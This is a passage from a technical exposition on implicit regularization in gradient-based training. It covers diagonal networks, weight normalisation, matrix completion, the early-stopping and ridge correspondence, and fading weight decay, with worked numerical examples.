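This example approaches its sparse limit quickly because the first input is twice the second. With the input (2, 1.9), the limit is still (2.5, 0), but α = 0.01 gives about (1.58, 0.97), and reducing the second coefficient to 0.02 requires an α of about 10⁻²⁰. Woodworth and colleagues prove that, in general, a moderately large α is enough to approximate the minimum Euclidean norm, while approximating the minimum sum of absolute values can require an exponentially small α. Using third or higher powers of the weights instead of squares allows a larger α without changing the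 limit.

Unequal starting values also affect the solution only at large scale. If uᵢ and vᵢ start at αaᵢ, the large-scale penalty becomes Σ wᵢ²/aᵢ², which gives the same bias as a fixed preconditioner with diagonal entries aᵢ². The aᵢ drop out in the small-scale limit.

Which bias is better depends on the true coefficients. If only r of the d coefficients are nonzero and the inputs are Gaussian, the small-scale limit needs on the order of r log d examples to predict well, while the minimum-Euclidean-norm solution needs on the order of d. However, training from a small initialization is slow because it starts near the saddle point u = v = 0.

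### Where ridge regression and training part ways

A ridge penalty on the trainable weights adds (λ/2)(‖u‖² + ‖v‖²) to the loss. For a given wᵢ, the penalty on uᵢ and vᵢ is smallest when one of them is zero, and it then equals (λ/2)|wᵢ|. As λ falls to zero, ridge regression therefore selects the exact fit with the smallest Σ|wᵢ|, which in the example is (2.5, 0) for any α. Unpenalised training approaches (2.5, 0) only as α approaches zero, and from α = 1 it converges to (2.04, 0.92).

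Penalising distance from the starting point fixed this kind of mismatch for plain linear regression, but it does not here. Woodworth and colleagues compute the penalty on w that corresponds to distance from the start in u and v. This penalty has the same two limits as Q but differs in between, and it approaches Σ|wᵢ| at a much larger α than Q does.

In the small-start limit, training still has a match with the lasso, which is least squares with a penalty on Σ|wᵢ|. Vaškevičius, Kanade and Rebeschini, in *Implicit Regularization for Optimal Sparse Recovery*, showed that a small start and early stopping recover sparse coefficients from noisy labels at the best possible rate, with the number of steps divided by log(1/α) corresponding to 1/λ. They also saw clear differences between the training path and the lasso path. Berthier (2025), in *Diagonal Linear Networks and the Lasso Regularization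 Path*, explains the qualitative differences by showing that the lasso path corresponds to the mean of w over training so far, not to its current value.

That match becomes exact as the starting weights shrink to zero, if every coordinate of the lasso solution divided by its penalty changes monotonically as the penalty shrinks. This condition held in 76% of 1,000 random problems with four coefficients and three examples. In the problems that Berthier plots, including those that violate the condition, the averaged path came within 4% of the best lasso objective. In *Compressive Sensing*, Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026) use the result for small starting weights to connect the theory of training with the older theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements.

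### Weight normalisation

Weight normalisation sets w = g·d, where g is a scale and d is a unit vector, and trains g and d separately. Wu, Dobriban and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization and Convergence for Weight Normalization*, study this method for least squares with more weights than examples.

Let d⊥ be the null-space part of d, and let the scale learn c times as fast as the direction. Data never push d⊥ directly, but whenever the rest of d grows, d⊥ has to shrink to keep the total length at one. In the limit of small steps, Wu and colleagues find that

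‖d⊥‖ · exp(g²/2c)

stays constant during training. So if the scale grows, the null-space part of the direction shrinks exponentially. The null-space part of the final weights has length g‖d⊥‖, with both factors at their final values. Plain gradient descent would keep the corresponding starting length.

In the example with input (2, 1) and target 5, start in the null space, along (−1, 2), and let c = 1:

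| Length of the start | Leftover with gradient descent | Leftover with weight normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.94 |

Weight normalisation helps when training starts far from zero but slightly hurts close to zero, because a small scale has to grow while the direction is still wrong. Updating the scale more slowly helps a great deal. With c = 0.1 and a start of length 1, the leftover falls to about 5 × 10⁻⁹. Wu and colleagues also prove that training only the direction to convergence, before releasing the scale, leads to the minimum-norm solution.

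The effect reverses if the scale has to shrink. For example, the weights might start with a row-space part of (3.5, 1.75), which predicts 8.75 instead of 5, and a null-space part of length 0.5. Gradient descent leaves the null-space part unchanged, while weight normalisation increases its length to about 2.6. So weight normalisation works from a random start only when that start is shorter than the solution.

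### Linear networks with one hidden layer

The coefficients of a linear network with one hidden layer are the product of two weight matrices, W = UVᵀ. U has one row per input feature, V has one row per output, and both have h columns, one per hidden unit. In *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks*, Min, Tarmoun and colleagues (2021) ask when gradient flow on U and V ends at the minimum-norm W.

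We can split U into a row-space part U₁ and a null-space part U₂. As before, gradients never change U₂. But the null-space part of W is U₂Vᵀ, and V does change, so starting with W = 0 is not enough to guarantee the minimum-norm solution. For example, suppose the network has a single hidden unit with v = 0 and a u whose row-space and null-space parts both have length 1. It initially predicts zero for every input, but training on the example with target 5 ends with v ≈ 1.34, which leaves W with a null-space part of length about 1.34.

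It is sufficient that U₂Vᵀ = 0 and U₂U₁ᵀ = 0 at initialization. The rate of change of each product is proportional to the other product, so if both start at zero, both stay at zero. Setting U to zero and drawing V at random satisfies both conditions, but setting V to zero and drawing U at random generally violates the second.

Training must also converge. In a model with two weights u and v and loss ½(y − uv)², the difference δ = u² − v² never changes during training, and the loss falls at the relative rate 2√(δ² + 4u²v²). This rate stays above a positive constant, so training converges, if u and v start with different magnitudes or if the starting loss is below the loss at uv = 0. Min and colleagues extend both conditions to matrices.

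Random starting weights nearly satisfy the conditions when the network is wide. If the starting weights have variance 1/h, each entry of U₂Vᵀ is a sum of h random products and has a standard deviation of about 1/√h, or 0.01 for 10,000 hidden units. Min and colleagues prove a bound on the distance from the minimum-norm solution for this kind of random start.

### Matrix factorisation

In matrix factorisation the unknown is a matrix M = UVᵀ, and each training example gives one linear measurement of it. In matrix completion, the most common case, each measurement is a single entry. Soudry and colleagues describe a 2017 conjecture by Gunasekar and others that gradient descent, with a vanishingly small start and vanishingly small steps, reaches the exact fit with the smallest nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. The nuclear norm is the natural matrix version of Σ|wᵢ|, and minimising it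 favours matrices of low rank.

Woodworth and colleagues prove a result of this type for measurement matrices that commute with one another. If training converges to an exact fit, it minimises the penalty Q applied to the singular values. The relevant scale is the size of the initial M's entries times √k, where U and V have k columns. A factorisation with very large k can therefore behave like the large-α case and minimise the Euclidean norm, even though its initial predictions are close to zero. Single-entry measurements do not commute, but in their completion experiments, training from a small enough start still came close to the smallest nuclear norm and recovered low-rank matrices.

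In 2020 Noam Razin and Nadav Cohen presented a matrix completion problem in which training drives every norm to infinity. The matrix is 2 × 2, with both off-diagonal entries known to be 1 and the bottom-right entry known to be 0. Any number m in the top-left corner fits the known entries exactly. The completed matrix has nuclear norm √(m² + 4) and Euclidean norm √(m² + 2), so both norms are smallest at m = 0.

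Start training at U = V = αI. The problem is symmetric, so U and V remain equal and M = UUᵀ is always positive semidefinite. For a 2 × 2 matrix this implies

M₁₁M₂₂ ≥ M₁₂².

Training drives M₁₂ to 1 and M₂₂ to 0, so the inequality forces M₁₁ to infinity for every α > 0, however small. M₁₁ grows slowly, roughly as the cube root of 2t, so from α = 1 it reaches 100 only at around t = 500,000. The same can happen without the symmetry. If UᵀU = VᵀV at the start, the determinant of M never changes sign, and if it starts positive, a vanishing loss again sends M₁₁ to infinity.

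All the exact completions have determinant −1, so they have rank two, and training approaches none of them. The second singular value of M shrinks to zero while the first grows, so M approaches a matrix of rank one. A preference for low rank would favor this path, but no penalty that increases with a norm would. This does not contradict the theorem for commuting measurements, because these measurements do not commute and training never converges to an exact fit. But the example shows that the nuclear norm does not describe the implicit bias in general, and Berthier writes that nobody yet knows how to describe it for networks more complex than diagonal ones.

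## Matching a finite training time to a finite penalty

Gradient descent from zero and ridge regression with a vanishing penalty have the same limit, but every real training run stops before reaching it. The usual ridge counterpart of a run that stops at time t has penalty λ = 1/t. This match is close, but it is never exact when the data have several different positive eigenvalues.

### Why λ = 1/t

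The spectral filters are 1 − exp(−ts) for gradient flow and s/(s + λ) for ridge regression. When s is small, they are close to ts and s/λ respectively, so they approximately agree if λ = 1/t. With this choice, both methods fit directions with s far above λ almost completely and barely fit those with s far below it.

Between these extremes the filters differ. At t = 10, with the matching penalty λ = 0.1, they take these values:

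| Eigenvalue s | Gradient flow, t = 10 | Ridge, λ = 0.1 | Penalty that would match the flow exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99995 | 0.909 | 0.000045 |
| 0.1 | 0.632 | 0.5 | 0.058 |
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.095 |

Ridge regression still falls 9% short of the full fit in the strongest direction, where gradient flow has essentially finished. Lowering λ to 0.000045 would make the two methods match in that row but make the match much worse in the other two, because the ridge filter for s = 0.01 would rise to 0.996.

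With λ = 1/t, gradient flow's filter is always larger than ridge's, by a factor that depends only on ts. The factor is close to 1 when ts is very small or very large, and peaks just below 1.2985 near ts = 1.79. The gradient flow weights are therefore at most 30% longer than the ridge weights, and the angle between them is at most about 7.5 degrees.

### The penalty that matches exactly

The last column of the table comes from setting s/(s + q) equal to 1 − exp(−ts) and solving for q. Ali and colleagues turn this into an exact statement about the whole weight vector. At every time t > 0, the gradient flow solution w(t) is the unique minimiser of

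L(w) + ½ Σᵢ qᵢ (vᵢᵀw)², where qᵢ = sᵢ / (exp(tsᵢ) − 1).

This is ridge regression with a separate penalty for each eigenvector of the data. As sᵢ goes to zero, qᵢ tends to 1/t, which is the penalty on null directions. The penalty is smaller for larger eigenvalues: it is 0.58/t when tsᵢ = 1 and 0.034/t when tsᵢ = 5. As training continues, the penalty on every direction with a positive eigenvalue shrinks exponentially, faster than the ridge penalty 1/t.

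The penalty for gradient descent has the same form. After k steps of size ε, with ε below 1/sₘₐₓ, the penalty on direction i is sᵢ / ((1 − εsᵢ)⁻ᵏ − 1), slightly smaller than the flow's penalty at t = kε. After one step, the penalty is 1/ε − sᵢ. For the example with input (1, 2) and ε = 0.1, that is 10 − 5 = 5, which is why the first step landed exactly on the ridge solution for λ = 5.

Both penalties correspond to Bayesian priors on θ. If the labels are Xθ plus normal noise of variance σ², ridge regression gives the best estimate of θ under a normal prior with mean zero and variance σ²/(nλ) in every direction. Gradient flow gives the best estimate under the same prior except that the variance along vᵢ is σ²/(nqᵢ). At t = 10 this variance is about 10.5 σ²/n for s = 0.01, 17 σ²/n for s = 0.1 and 22,000 σ²/n for s = 1. Stopping gradient flow early therefore amounts to assuming that the true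 weights tend to be larger in the directions where the inputs vary most.

### A bound on the extra error

Two scalar inequalities show that this bet never costs much. Suppose y = Xθ + u, where the noise terms in u are uncorrelated and have mean zero and variance σ², and treat X as fixed. The minimum-norm solution estimates θᵢ = vᵢᵀθ with noise of variance σ²/(nsᵢ) when sᵢ > 0. A method with filter value g in that direction therefore has an expected squared error of

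(1 − g)² θᵢ² + g² σ²/(nsᵢ).

The first term is the bias from the part of the signal that the method has not fitted, and the second is the variance from the noise that it has fitted. With x = tsᵢ and λ = 1/t, g is 1 − exp(−x) for gradient flow and x/(1 + x) for ridge regression, so 1 − g is exp(−x) and 1/(1 + x), respectively.

1. Since exp(x) ≥ 1 + x, we have exp(−x) ≤ 1/(1 + x). The flow's bias term is never larger than the ridge bias term.
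2. The ratio of 1 − exp(−x) to x/(1 + x) is the factor that peaks just below 1.2985. Squaring it shows that the flow's variance term is at most 1.69 times the ridge variance term.

In a null direction both methods leave the weight at zero, so both have error θᵢ². Adding up the errors over all directions gives the theorem of Ali and colleagues: for every X, θ and t, the expected value of ‖w(t) − θ‖² is at most 1.69 times the same error for ridge regression with λ = 1/t. The bound also holds for the prediction error on the training inputs, because that error only multiplies each direction's term by sᵢ.

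The worst case for gradient flow relative to ridge regression is a problem with no signal, in which every positive eigenvalue is close to 1.79/t. The error of ridge regression has no comparable bound relative to that of gradient flow. If θ has length 1 and lies along an eigenvector with s = 1, and the labels are noiseless, the squared error at t = 10 is about 0.008 for ridge regression and 0.000000002 for gradient flow.

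The same proof works for a loss that already contains a ridge penalty. *Comparing regularisation paths of (conjugate) gradient estimators in ridge regression* compares gradient flow on L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖², stopped at time t, with ridge regression at the penalty λ + 1/t. The factor is again 1.2985², here for a prediction error on the training inputs that includes the penalty. So a run with an explicit penalty of 0.01, stopped at t = 100, behaves roughly like ridge regression with a penalty of 0.02.

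For conjugate gradients the proven constant is much looser. It is at least 26 relative to gradient flow and also depends on the eigenvalues. It stays bounded if the eigenvalues decay exponentially or like i^(−α) with α > 1, but can grow with the number of weights if they decay more slowly.

### When the signal has no preferred direction

Many analyses assume that θ is random, with mean zero and the same variance r²/p in every direction. The expected error in direction i is then smallest when the filter equals

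sᵢ/(sᵢ + λ*), with λ* = σ²p/(nr²).

This is the ridge filter, so ridge regression with the single penalty λ* is optimal in every direction. Gradient flow passes through the optimal value at time ln(1 + sᵢ/λ*)/sᵢ. This time differs between eigenvalues, so no single stopping time is optimal in every direction. With λ* = 0.1, the best time to stop is 2.4 for s = 1, 6.9 for s = 0.1 and 9.5 for s = 0.01.

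Ali and colleagues prove that the error of gradient flow at its best stopping time is at most 1.22 times that of ridge regression at λ*. The same bound holds for the prediction error on new inputs.

The gap was even smaller in their simulations. With 500 examples, 1,000 weights, independent normal inputs and σ² = r² = 1, the error of gradient flow was at most 1.2164 times that of ridge regression with λ = 1/t anywhere along the path, and its lowest error was 1.0036 times ridge regression's lowest. In this setting λ* is 2 and the positive eigenvalues lie between about 0.17 and 5.8, so the best stopping times for the different directions range only from 0.23 to 0.48, and a single stopping time works almost as well as a separate one for each direction.

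Pairing points on the two paths whose weight vectors have the same length, instead of pairing them by λ = 1/t, lowered the largest ratio to 1.0050. The flow's weights are longer than the ridge weights at λ = 1/t, so this pairing uses a slightly smaller λ. Ali and colleagues had no theory to explain why it works so well.

The gap is small, but *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* proves that unpenalised gradient descent cannot match the test error of ridge regression at λ* unless all the positive eigenvalues are equal. The proof assumes that the signal has no preferred direction and that new inputs vary in every direction. With a penalty of at least λ* in the loss and a step size of at most 1/(sₘₐₓ + λ), the test error falls at every step, because the filter in each direction rises towards a ceiling no higher than its best value and so cannot overshoot.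 Early stopping then has no benefit, and the best plan is to set λ = λ* and train for as long as the budget allows.

That plan requires a value for λ*, and practitioners usually search for one among a limited number of candidates. Richards, Dobriban and Rebeschini (2021), in *Comparing Classes of Estimators*, asked whether k ridge penalties on an evenly spaced grid contain a better candidate than k successive iterates of gradient descent. With a large number of positive eigenvalues, the answer depends on how fast they decay:

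- Gradient descent wins if the eigenvalues decay like i^(−α) with α < 1 and the signal is strong relative to the noise.
- Ridge regression wins if they decay like i^(−α) with α > 1, or exponentially.

When all the eigenvalues are equal, the best possible set of k candidates consists of iterates of gradient descent with a step size inversely proportional to the step number. So ridge regression can lose its advantage when the grid is coarse, even in the setting that favours it most.

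### When the signal lies in the strong directions

Real signals often do have preferred directions, and then gradient descent can do much better than any ridge penalty. Suppose that θ has length 1 and lies along one eigenvector with s = 1. Suppose also that another 100 eigenvectors have s = 0.01 and carry no signal, and that σ²/n = 0.0001. The lowest expected value of ‖w − θ‖² is about 0.0166 for ridge regression, at λ = 0.1, and about 0.0020 for gradient flow, at t = 3.95.

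Ridge regression has a harder trade-off, because lowering λ to reduce bias in the strong direction also increases the noise from the 100 weak directions. Gradient flow fits the strong direction exponentially fast, before its estimate has moved far in the weak ones.

The 1.69 bound for new inputs required a signal without preferred directions. New inputs generally have a covariance whose eigenvectors differ from those of the training data, so the errors in different directions mix. Ali and colleagues did not know whether the bound holds for a fixed θ. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2026) settles the question up to the size of the constant. It shows that for every ridge penalty, there is a stopping time at which the excess risk of gradient descent (its test error beyond the best achievable) is at most a constant times that of ridge regression.

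The stopping time is usually the familiar t = 1/λ. The exception arises when ridge regression fits so many directions that noise swamps its predictions. Gradient descent can then stop at time zero, because predicting zero for everything is no more than a constant factor worse. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The inputs are a linear transformation of independent random variables without heavy tails.
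- The label noise has mean zero and constant variance for every input.
- The variance of the signal is at most a fixed multiple of the noise variance.
- A symmetry condition on the signal holds, which the researchers describe as technical rather than fundamental.

The constant depends on the tails of the inputs and on the signal-to-noise limit, and it can exceed 1.69.

No such constant exists in the other direction. Wu and colleagues derive how fast the worst-case excess risk falls with the sample size n when the i-th eigenvalue of the input covariance decays like i^(−a), with a > 1. They describe the signal by a number r ≥ 0, which is larger when the signal is more concentrated in the high-variance directions. Gradient descent stopped at the right time achieves the rate n^(−2ar/(1 + 2ar)) for every r, and no method has a better worst-case rate. Ridge regression matches this rate up to r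 = 1, but for larger r its worst-case rate stays at n^(−2a/(1 + 2a)). Statisticians call this saturation. With a = 2 and r = 3, a thousandfold increase in data cuts the worst-case excess risk by a factor of about 590 for gradient descent and about 250 for ridge regression.

This is consistent with the optimality of ridge regression at λ*, which holds on average over signals that are equally likely to point in any direction. The rates for r > 1 apply to signals weighted toward the strong directions.

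### One pass of stochastic gradient descent

Stochastic gradient descent that uses each example once also regularises without a penalty, because its total training time is limited. Wu and colleagues show that its counterpart of λ cannot fall below 1/n, up to a logarithmic factor, so it can underfit weak directions that matter. In the power-law setting, a single pass reaches the best rate only if r is at least (a − 1)/(2a), which is 0.25 for a = 2. Full-batch gradient descent has no such limit because it can keep training on the same data.

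If the eigenvalues decay quickly and without large gaps, gradient descent is at most a constant factor worse than one pass of stochastic gradient descent. Power laws with a > 1 and exponential decay both meet this condition.

Without that condition, either method can outperform the other. In the example where gradient descent does worse, one direction has variance n^(−0.9) and carries the whole signal, while at least n² other directions have tiny equal variances that add up to about 1. Each training input then has a component in these low-variance directions that is almost orthogonal to those of all the other inputs. Gradient descent partly fits each label through this component, which is useless for predicting on new inputs. This acts like a built-in ridge penalty of about 1/n that longer training cannot remove.

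Gradient descent therefore has an excess risk of at least order n^(−0.2) no matter when it stops, even with noiseless labels. Stochastic gradient descent reaches order (log n)/n because it uses a fresh example at every step, and what it has learned in the private components of earlier examples does not hide the signal in the next one.

This example matters less in practice than the exponents suggest. With noiseless labels, the excess risk of gradient descent at convergence is about 1/(1 + n^0.1)², which is 0.08 for n = 10,000. The excess risk of stochastic gradient descent with the theorem's step sizes is about exp(−n^0.1/ln n), or 0.76 for the same n. Stochastic gradient descent has the lower excess risk only when n reaches roughly 10³⁰.

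### Losses other than squared error

Spectral filters exist only for squared error, but the match between time and penalty survives in a weaker form for any smooth convex loss. Let w be the weights after k small enough steps of size ε from zero, set λ = 1/(kε), and let u minimise L(u) + (λ/2)‖u‖². Paik and colleagues prove an inequality for gradient descent that holds for every comparison vector, including u:

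L(w) + (λ/2)‖w − u‖² ≤ L(u) + (λ/2)‖u‖².

Since u minimises the penalised loss, whose curvature is at least λ in every direction, a second inequality holds:

L(u) + (λ/2)‖u‖² + (λ/2)‖w − u‖² ≤ L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖².

Adding the two cancels every loss term and leaves ‖w − u‖² ≤ ½‖w‖², so the ridge solution lies within 0.71‖w‖ of the gradient descent solution. The angle between them is therefore at most 45 degrees, and w is between 0.585 and 3.415 times as long as u. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) states this result.

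The bounds are much looser than the 30% and 7.5 degrees for least squares. Without further assumptions, they cannot shrink to zero as training time grows, because some convex losses have a curved set of minimisers, on which gradient descent and the vanishing penalty converge to different points.

Paik and colleagues also use their inequality to compare objective values. In the notation used here, L(w) + (λ/4)‖w‖² always lies between the minimum values of the ridge objective with penalties λ/2 and 2λ.

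For logistic regression on separable data, both paths go to infinity in the same direction. Wu and colleagues show that, with a suitable choice of λ for each t, the distance between the paths shrinks to zero if the support vectors span the same space as all the training inputs. This condition always holds when every example is a support vector. Without it, the distance can grow without limit, as it does for two examples with inputs (γ, 0) and (γ, γ₂), where 0 < γ₂ < γ < 1 and both labels are 1. The proven lower bound on this distance grows extremely slowly. It is proportional to ln ln ‖w‖, which is only 2.6 when ‖w‖ is one million.

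Stopping also plays a different role in logistic regression, because training has no finite endpoint. Wu and colleagues study the case with more weights than examples, using Gaussian inputs whose labels follow a logistic model with true weights θ, so some labels are unpredictable. As training continues, the predicted probabilities approach 0 or 1, the logistic loss on new data grows to infinity, and the probabilities remain wrong however much data there is.

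With a well-chosen stopping time, the logistic loss on new data instead approaches the best achievable value as n grows, and the predicted probabilities approach the true ones. The rule stops training once the training loss falls to that of θ, or of a truncated version of θ. Since θ is unknown, this is a guarantee about the best stopping time rather than a practical method.

The difference also affects the predicted classes. For one family of problems with a sparse signal, every classifier that fits all the training labels has an excess error rate of at least order 1/√(ln n). Halving that bound requires raising n to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 examples to a trillion. Early-stopped gradient descent needs only polynomially many examples to reach a given excess error.

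### What "to convergence" costs

Gradient flow needs t = 4.6/s to cover 99% of the distance in a direction with eigenvalue s, so a direction with s = 0.0001 needs t of about 46,000. If the largest eigenvalue is 1 and the step size is 1, that is about 46,000 full-batch steps.

Random inputs with independent entries rarely cause this problem. With 500 examples and 1,000 weights, the smallest positive eigenvalue is about 0.17, and t = 27 is enough. Strongly correlated inputs can cause it. If 1,000 positive eigenvalues decay like 1/i², a run with t = 46,000 covers at least 99% of the distance in only the first 100 directions, and the last direction needs t = 4.6 million to get that far.

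The training loss can be close to its minimum while the weights are still far from the minimum-norm solution. Suppose the eigenvalues are 1, 0.01 and 0.0001, and the minimum-norm solution has a coordinate of 1 along each eigenvector. By t = 1,000 the loss has fallen by 99.99%, and a rule that stops training when the gradient norm drops below 0.0001 would already have ended the run.

The third coordinate, however, has covered only 9.5% of the distance to its final value. The weights are 0.90 away from the minimum-norm solution, whose length is 1.73, and they are close to the ridge solution for λ = 0.001. Like this one, many runs that people call converged fit the labels almost perfectly but still behave like ridge regression in their weakest directions.

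Watching the length of the weights doesn't help much either. In this example, doubling the training time from t = 1,000 to t = 2,000 increases the length only from 1.417 to 1.426. It is more reliable to divide 4.6 by the smallest positive eigenvalue of the n × n matrix XXᵀ/n and compare the result with the total training time (the sum of the step sizes). If the run is far too short, solving the n × n system for X⁺y directly often takes less computation than continuing to train.

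## Training with a small or fading weight decay

Many training runs include a small penalty from the first step to the last, usually as weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update. For plain gradient descent the update is

wₖ₊₁ = (1 − ελ) wₖ + (ε/n) Xᵀ(y − Xwₖ),

which is one gradient step on the ridge objective L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖². With small enough steps every start leads to the ridge solution w(λ), so a tiny weight decay seems to make the starting point irrelevant. It does, but only in runs that last far longer than it takes to fit the data.

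### Two speeds

Along the eigenvector vᵢ, gradient flow on the ridge objective follows dcᵢ/dt = bᵢ − (sᵢ + λ)cᵢ, and the solution is

cᵢ(t) = bᵢ/(sᵢ + λ) + exp(−(sᵢ + λ)t) · (cᵢ(0) − bᵢ/(sᵢ + λ)).

The coefficient along a direction that the data constrain converges at the rate sᵢ + λ. In a null direction, sᵢ and bᵢ are both zero, so the formula reduces to exp(−λt)cᵢ(0), and the initial component decays at the rate λ.

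Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, illustrates the gap with the single example (1, 1), label 2, and a start at (−1, 1), which without weight decay ends at (0, 2). With weight decay the path is

w(t) = 2/(2 + λ) · (1 − exp(−(2 + λ)t)) · (1, 1) + exp(−λt) · (−1, 1).

The table shows this path for λ = 0.01. The test error is the expected squared error on inputs whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, when the correct answer is x₁ + x₂.

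| Time t | Weights | Training loss | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−1, 1) | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | (0.00, 1.96) | 0.001 | 1.92 |
| 10 | (0.09, 1.90) | 0.00005 | 1.64 |
| 100 | (0.63, 1.36) | 0.00005 | 0.27 |
| 460 | (0.985, 1.005) | 0.00005 | 0.0003 |

The weights are close to (0, 2) by t = 2, but the null part takes until t ≈ 460 to shrink to 1% of its initial length. Musat trained this model with λ set to 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2. The training loss became very low after about ten steps, while the loss on 100 random test inputs took a few hundred steps to do the same.

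A larger λ makes the null part fade faster but worsens the fit. With λ = 0.2, the null part falls to 1% by t = 23, but the weights settle at (0.909, 0.909). To end near X⁺y, a run needs a λ well below the smallest positive eigenvalue and a training time well above 1/λ. With the earlier eigenvalue of 0.002 and its matching penalty λ ≈ 0.00002, the null part falls to 1% only by t ≈ 230,000, a hundred times as long as training from zero takes without a penalty.

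### The order of the limits

The result of training to convergence with a vanishing penalty can depend on which limit comes first. Let z₀ be the null-space part of the starting weights. If training runs forever at each fixed λ, and λ then goes to zero, the result is X⁺y. Taking λ to zero first removes the penalty, so training forever gives X⁺y + z₀.

For a start at zero the order makes no difference, because the distance from X⁺y is at most

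(exp(−sₘᵢₙt) + λ/(sₘᵢₙ + λ)) · ‖X⁺y‖,

which becomes small whenever t is large and λ is small, however the two get there. The same holds for any start in the row space, with a different constant. From any other start the outcome depends on the product λt. If t grows while λ shrinks and λt stays at a value κ, the weights tend to X⁺y + exp(−κ)z₀, so every point on the segment between the two answers (except the ends) is the limit for some κ.

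With a step size of 0.1, 10,000 steps and λ = 0.0001, the product λt is 0.1, and the final weights still contain 90% of z₀. In the earlier example with 1,000 weights and 100 training examples, a random start added 9 to the expected test error. Weight decay reduces this to 9·exp(−2λt), which falls below 0.01 once λt passes 3.4. With the same λ and step size, that takes 340,000 steps.

### Letting the penalty fade during training

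A constant penalty leaves a bias in the row space, and removing the penalty leaves the start in the null space. A penalty λ(t) that begins large and fades to zero can remove both. In the null space the solution becomes

z(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ(u) du) · z₀,

so training forgets the start exactly when the integral of λ(t) over all time is infinite. The row space imposes no further condition. There the gap to X⁺y shrinks at a rate of at least sₘᵢₙ, and the only thing pushing it open is a term proportional to λ(t), which fades.

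From the start (−1, 1), four schedules give quite different results:

| Penalty λ(t) | Share of z₀ left at t = 99 | Weights at t = 99 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 37% | (0.62, 1.37) | (0.995, 0.995) |
| 1/√(1 + t) | 0.000002% | (0.952, 0.952) | (1, 1) |
| 1/(1 + t) | 1% | (0.985, 1.005) | (1, 1) |
| 1/(1 + t)² | 37% | (0.63, 1.37) | (0.63, 1.37) |

A weight decay of 1/(1 + t) eventually removes the null part of the starting weights, because its integral, ln(1 + t), grows without limit. The integral of 1/(1 + t)² never exceeds 1, so at least 1/e of the null part survives however long training continues. A decay of 1/√(1 + t) removes the null part quickly but keeps the weights too small for a long time, because it is still 0.1 at t = 99.

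In discrete steps, the null part shrinks by a factor of 1 − εₖλₖ at step k, so it goes to zero when the sum of εₖλₖ diverges. If the step size shrinks fast enough, the sum converges even when λ is constant, and some of the initial null part remains.

### The same test for any convex loss

Attouch and Cominetti (*A dynamical approach to convex minimization*, 1996) studied this kind of coupling for steepest descent on a family of strictly convex functions that changes during the descent. They found conditions on the speed of change under which the path converges to the limit of the functions' minimisers. For the ridge penalty, Cominetti, Peypouquet and Sorin (*Strong asymptotic convergence of evolution equations governed by maximal monotone operators*, 2008) prove that gradient flow on any convex loss with a minimiser, plus the penalty, converges to the loss's minimum-norm minimiser from every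 starting point, provided only that the penalty coefficient fades to zero and its integral over time is infinite.

A short argument gives the result for smooth losses. Let w* be the shortest minimiser, let w(λ) minimise L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖², and let D = ½‖w(t) − w*‖². The penalised loss curves upward by at least λ in every direction, which leads to

dD/dt ≤ −λD + (λ/2)(‖w*‖² − ‖w(λ)‖²).

Both terms on the right contain the factor λ, so we can measure time by τ, the integral of λ up to time t. Measured in τ, D decays at rate 1 or faster, apart from a disturbance ½(‖w*‖² − ‖w(λ)‖²), which tends to zero because w(λ) tends to w* as the penalty fades. D must therefore go to zero if τ grows without limit, but the decay stops if τ approaches a finite value.

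Training with a slowly fading penalty therefore also converges to the minimum-norm minimiser for the convex losses on which training from zero does not. The theorem still requires that a minimiser exist, so it does not cover logistic regression on separable data.

*Accelerated gradient methods with strong convergence to the minimum norm minimizer* (Attouch, Chbani and Riahi, 2022) adds convergence rates. With λ(t) = δ/t and δ > 1, the excess training loss falls at least as fast as 1/t. With λ(t) = 1/tʳ and r between 0 and 1, the excess loss falls at least as fast as 1/tʳ, and the squared distance between the weights and the ridge solution for the current penalty falls at least as fast as 1/t^(1 − r). A slower fade thus keeps the weights closer to the ridge path, but they move along it more slowly. The theorems give no rate for the distance to w*. For a general convex loss, the ridge path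 can have infinite length, even when the loss is smooth.

### Momentum changes the threshold

Adly, Ho and Nguyen (2026), in *Accelerated Inertial Gradient Algorithms with Vanishing Tikhonov Regularization*, combine a fading penalty with Nesterov's method. ("Tikhonov regularisation" is another name for the ridge penalty.) Their algorithm is

yₖ = wₖ + (1 − δ√(ελₖ)) (wₖ − wₖ₋₁), wₖ₊₁ = yₖ − ε(∇L(yₖ) + λₖyₖ).

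With λₖ = 1/kᵖ and p between 0 and 2, and under conditions on ε and δ, the weights provably converge to the minimum-norm minimiser of any smooth convex loss that has a minimiser, and the excess loss falls at least as fast as 1/kᵖ. For p between 1 and 2 the penalties have a finite sum, so plain gradient descent with a constant step size would end at weights that still depend partly on where it started.

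The least-squares null space shows why momentum escapes this limit. In the limit of small steps, a null coordinate z obeys

z″ + δ√λ z′ + λz = 0,

the equation of a damped spring. It fades at a rate proportional to √λ instead of λ, and √λ is much larger when λ is small. With λ = 0.01, ε = 0.1 and δ = 2, the null part falls to 1% after roughly 210 steps, compared with about 4,600 for plain gradient descent. For a fading penalty, what matters is then whether √λₖ has an infinite sum, and for 1/kᵖ the boundary moves from p = 1 to p = 2.

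At p = 2, Adly and colleagues still prove that the loss falls like 1/k², but they do not guarantee convergence to the shortest minimiser. The spring equation with λ = c/t² suggests that this convergence depends on the constants, because its solutions behave like powers of t and fade only if δ√c is greater than 1. The gain also depends on the friction weakening along with the penalty. With constant friction, a null coordinate again fades at a rate proportional to λ, and the proven condition for reaching the shortest minimiser is again that the integral of λ(t) is infinite.

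### When the exact fits form a curved surface

In a nonlinear model the weights that fit the data usually form a curved surface, and the directions that leave the predictions unchanged differ from point to point. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, describe what a small constant weight decay does there. They study gradient flow on L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖² for a general loss L and make these assumptions:

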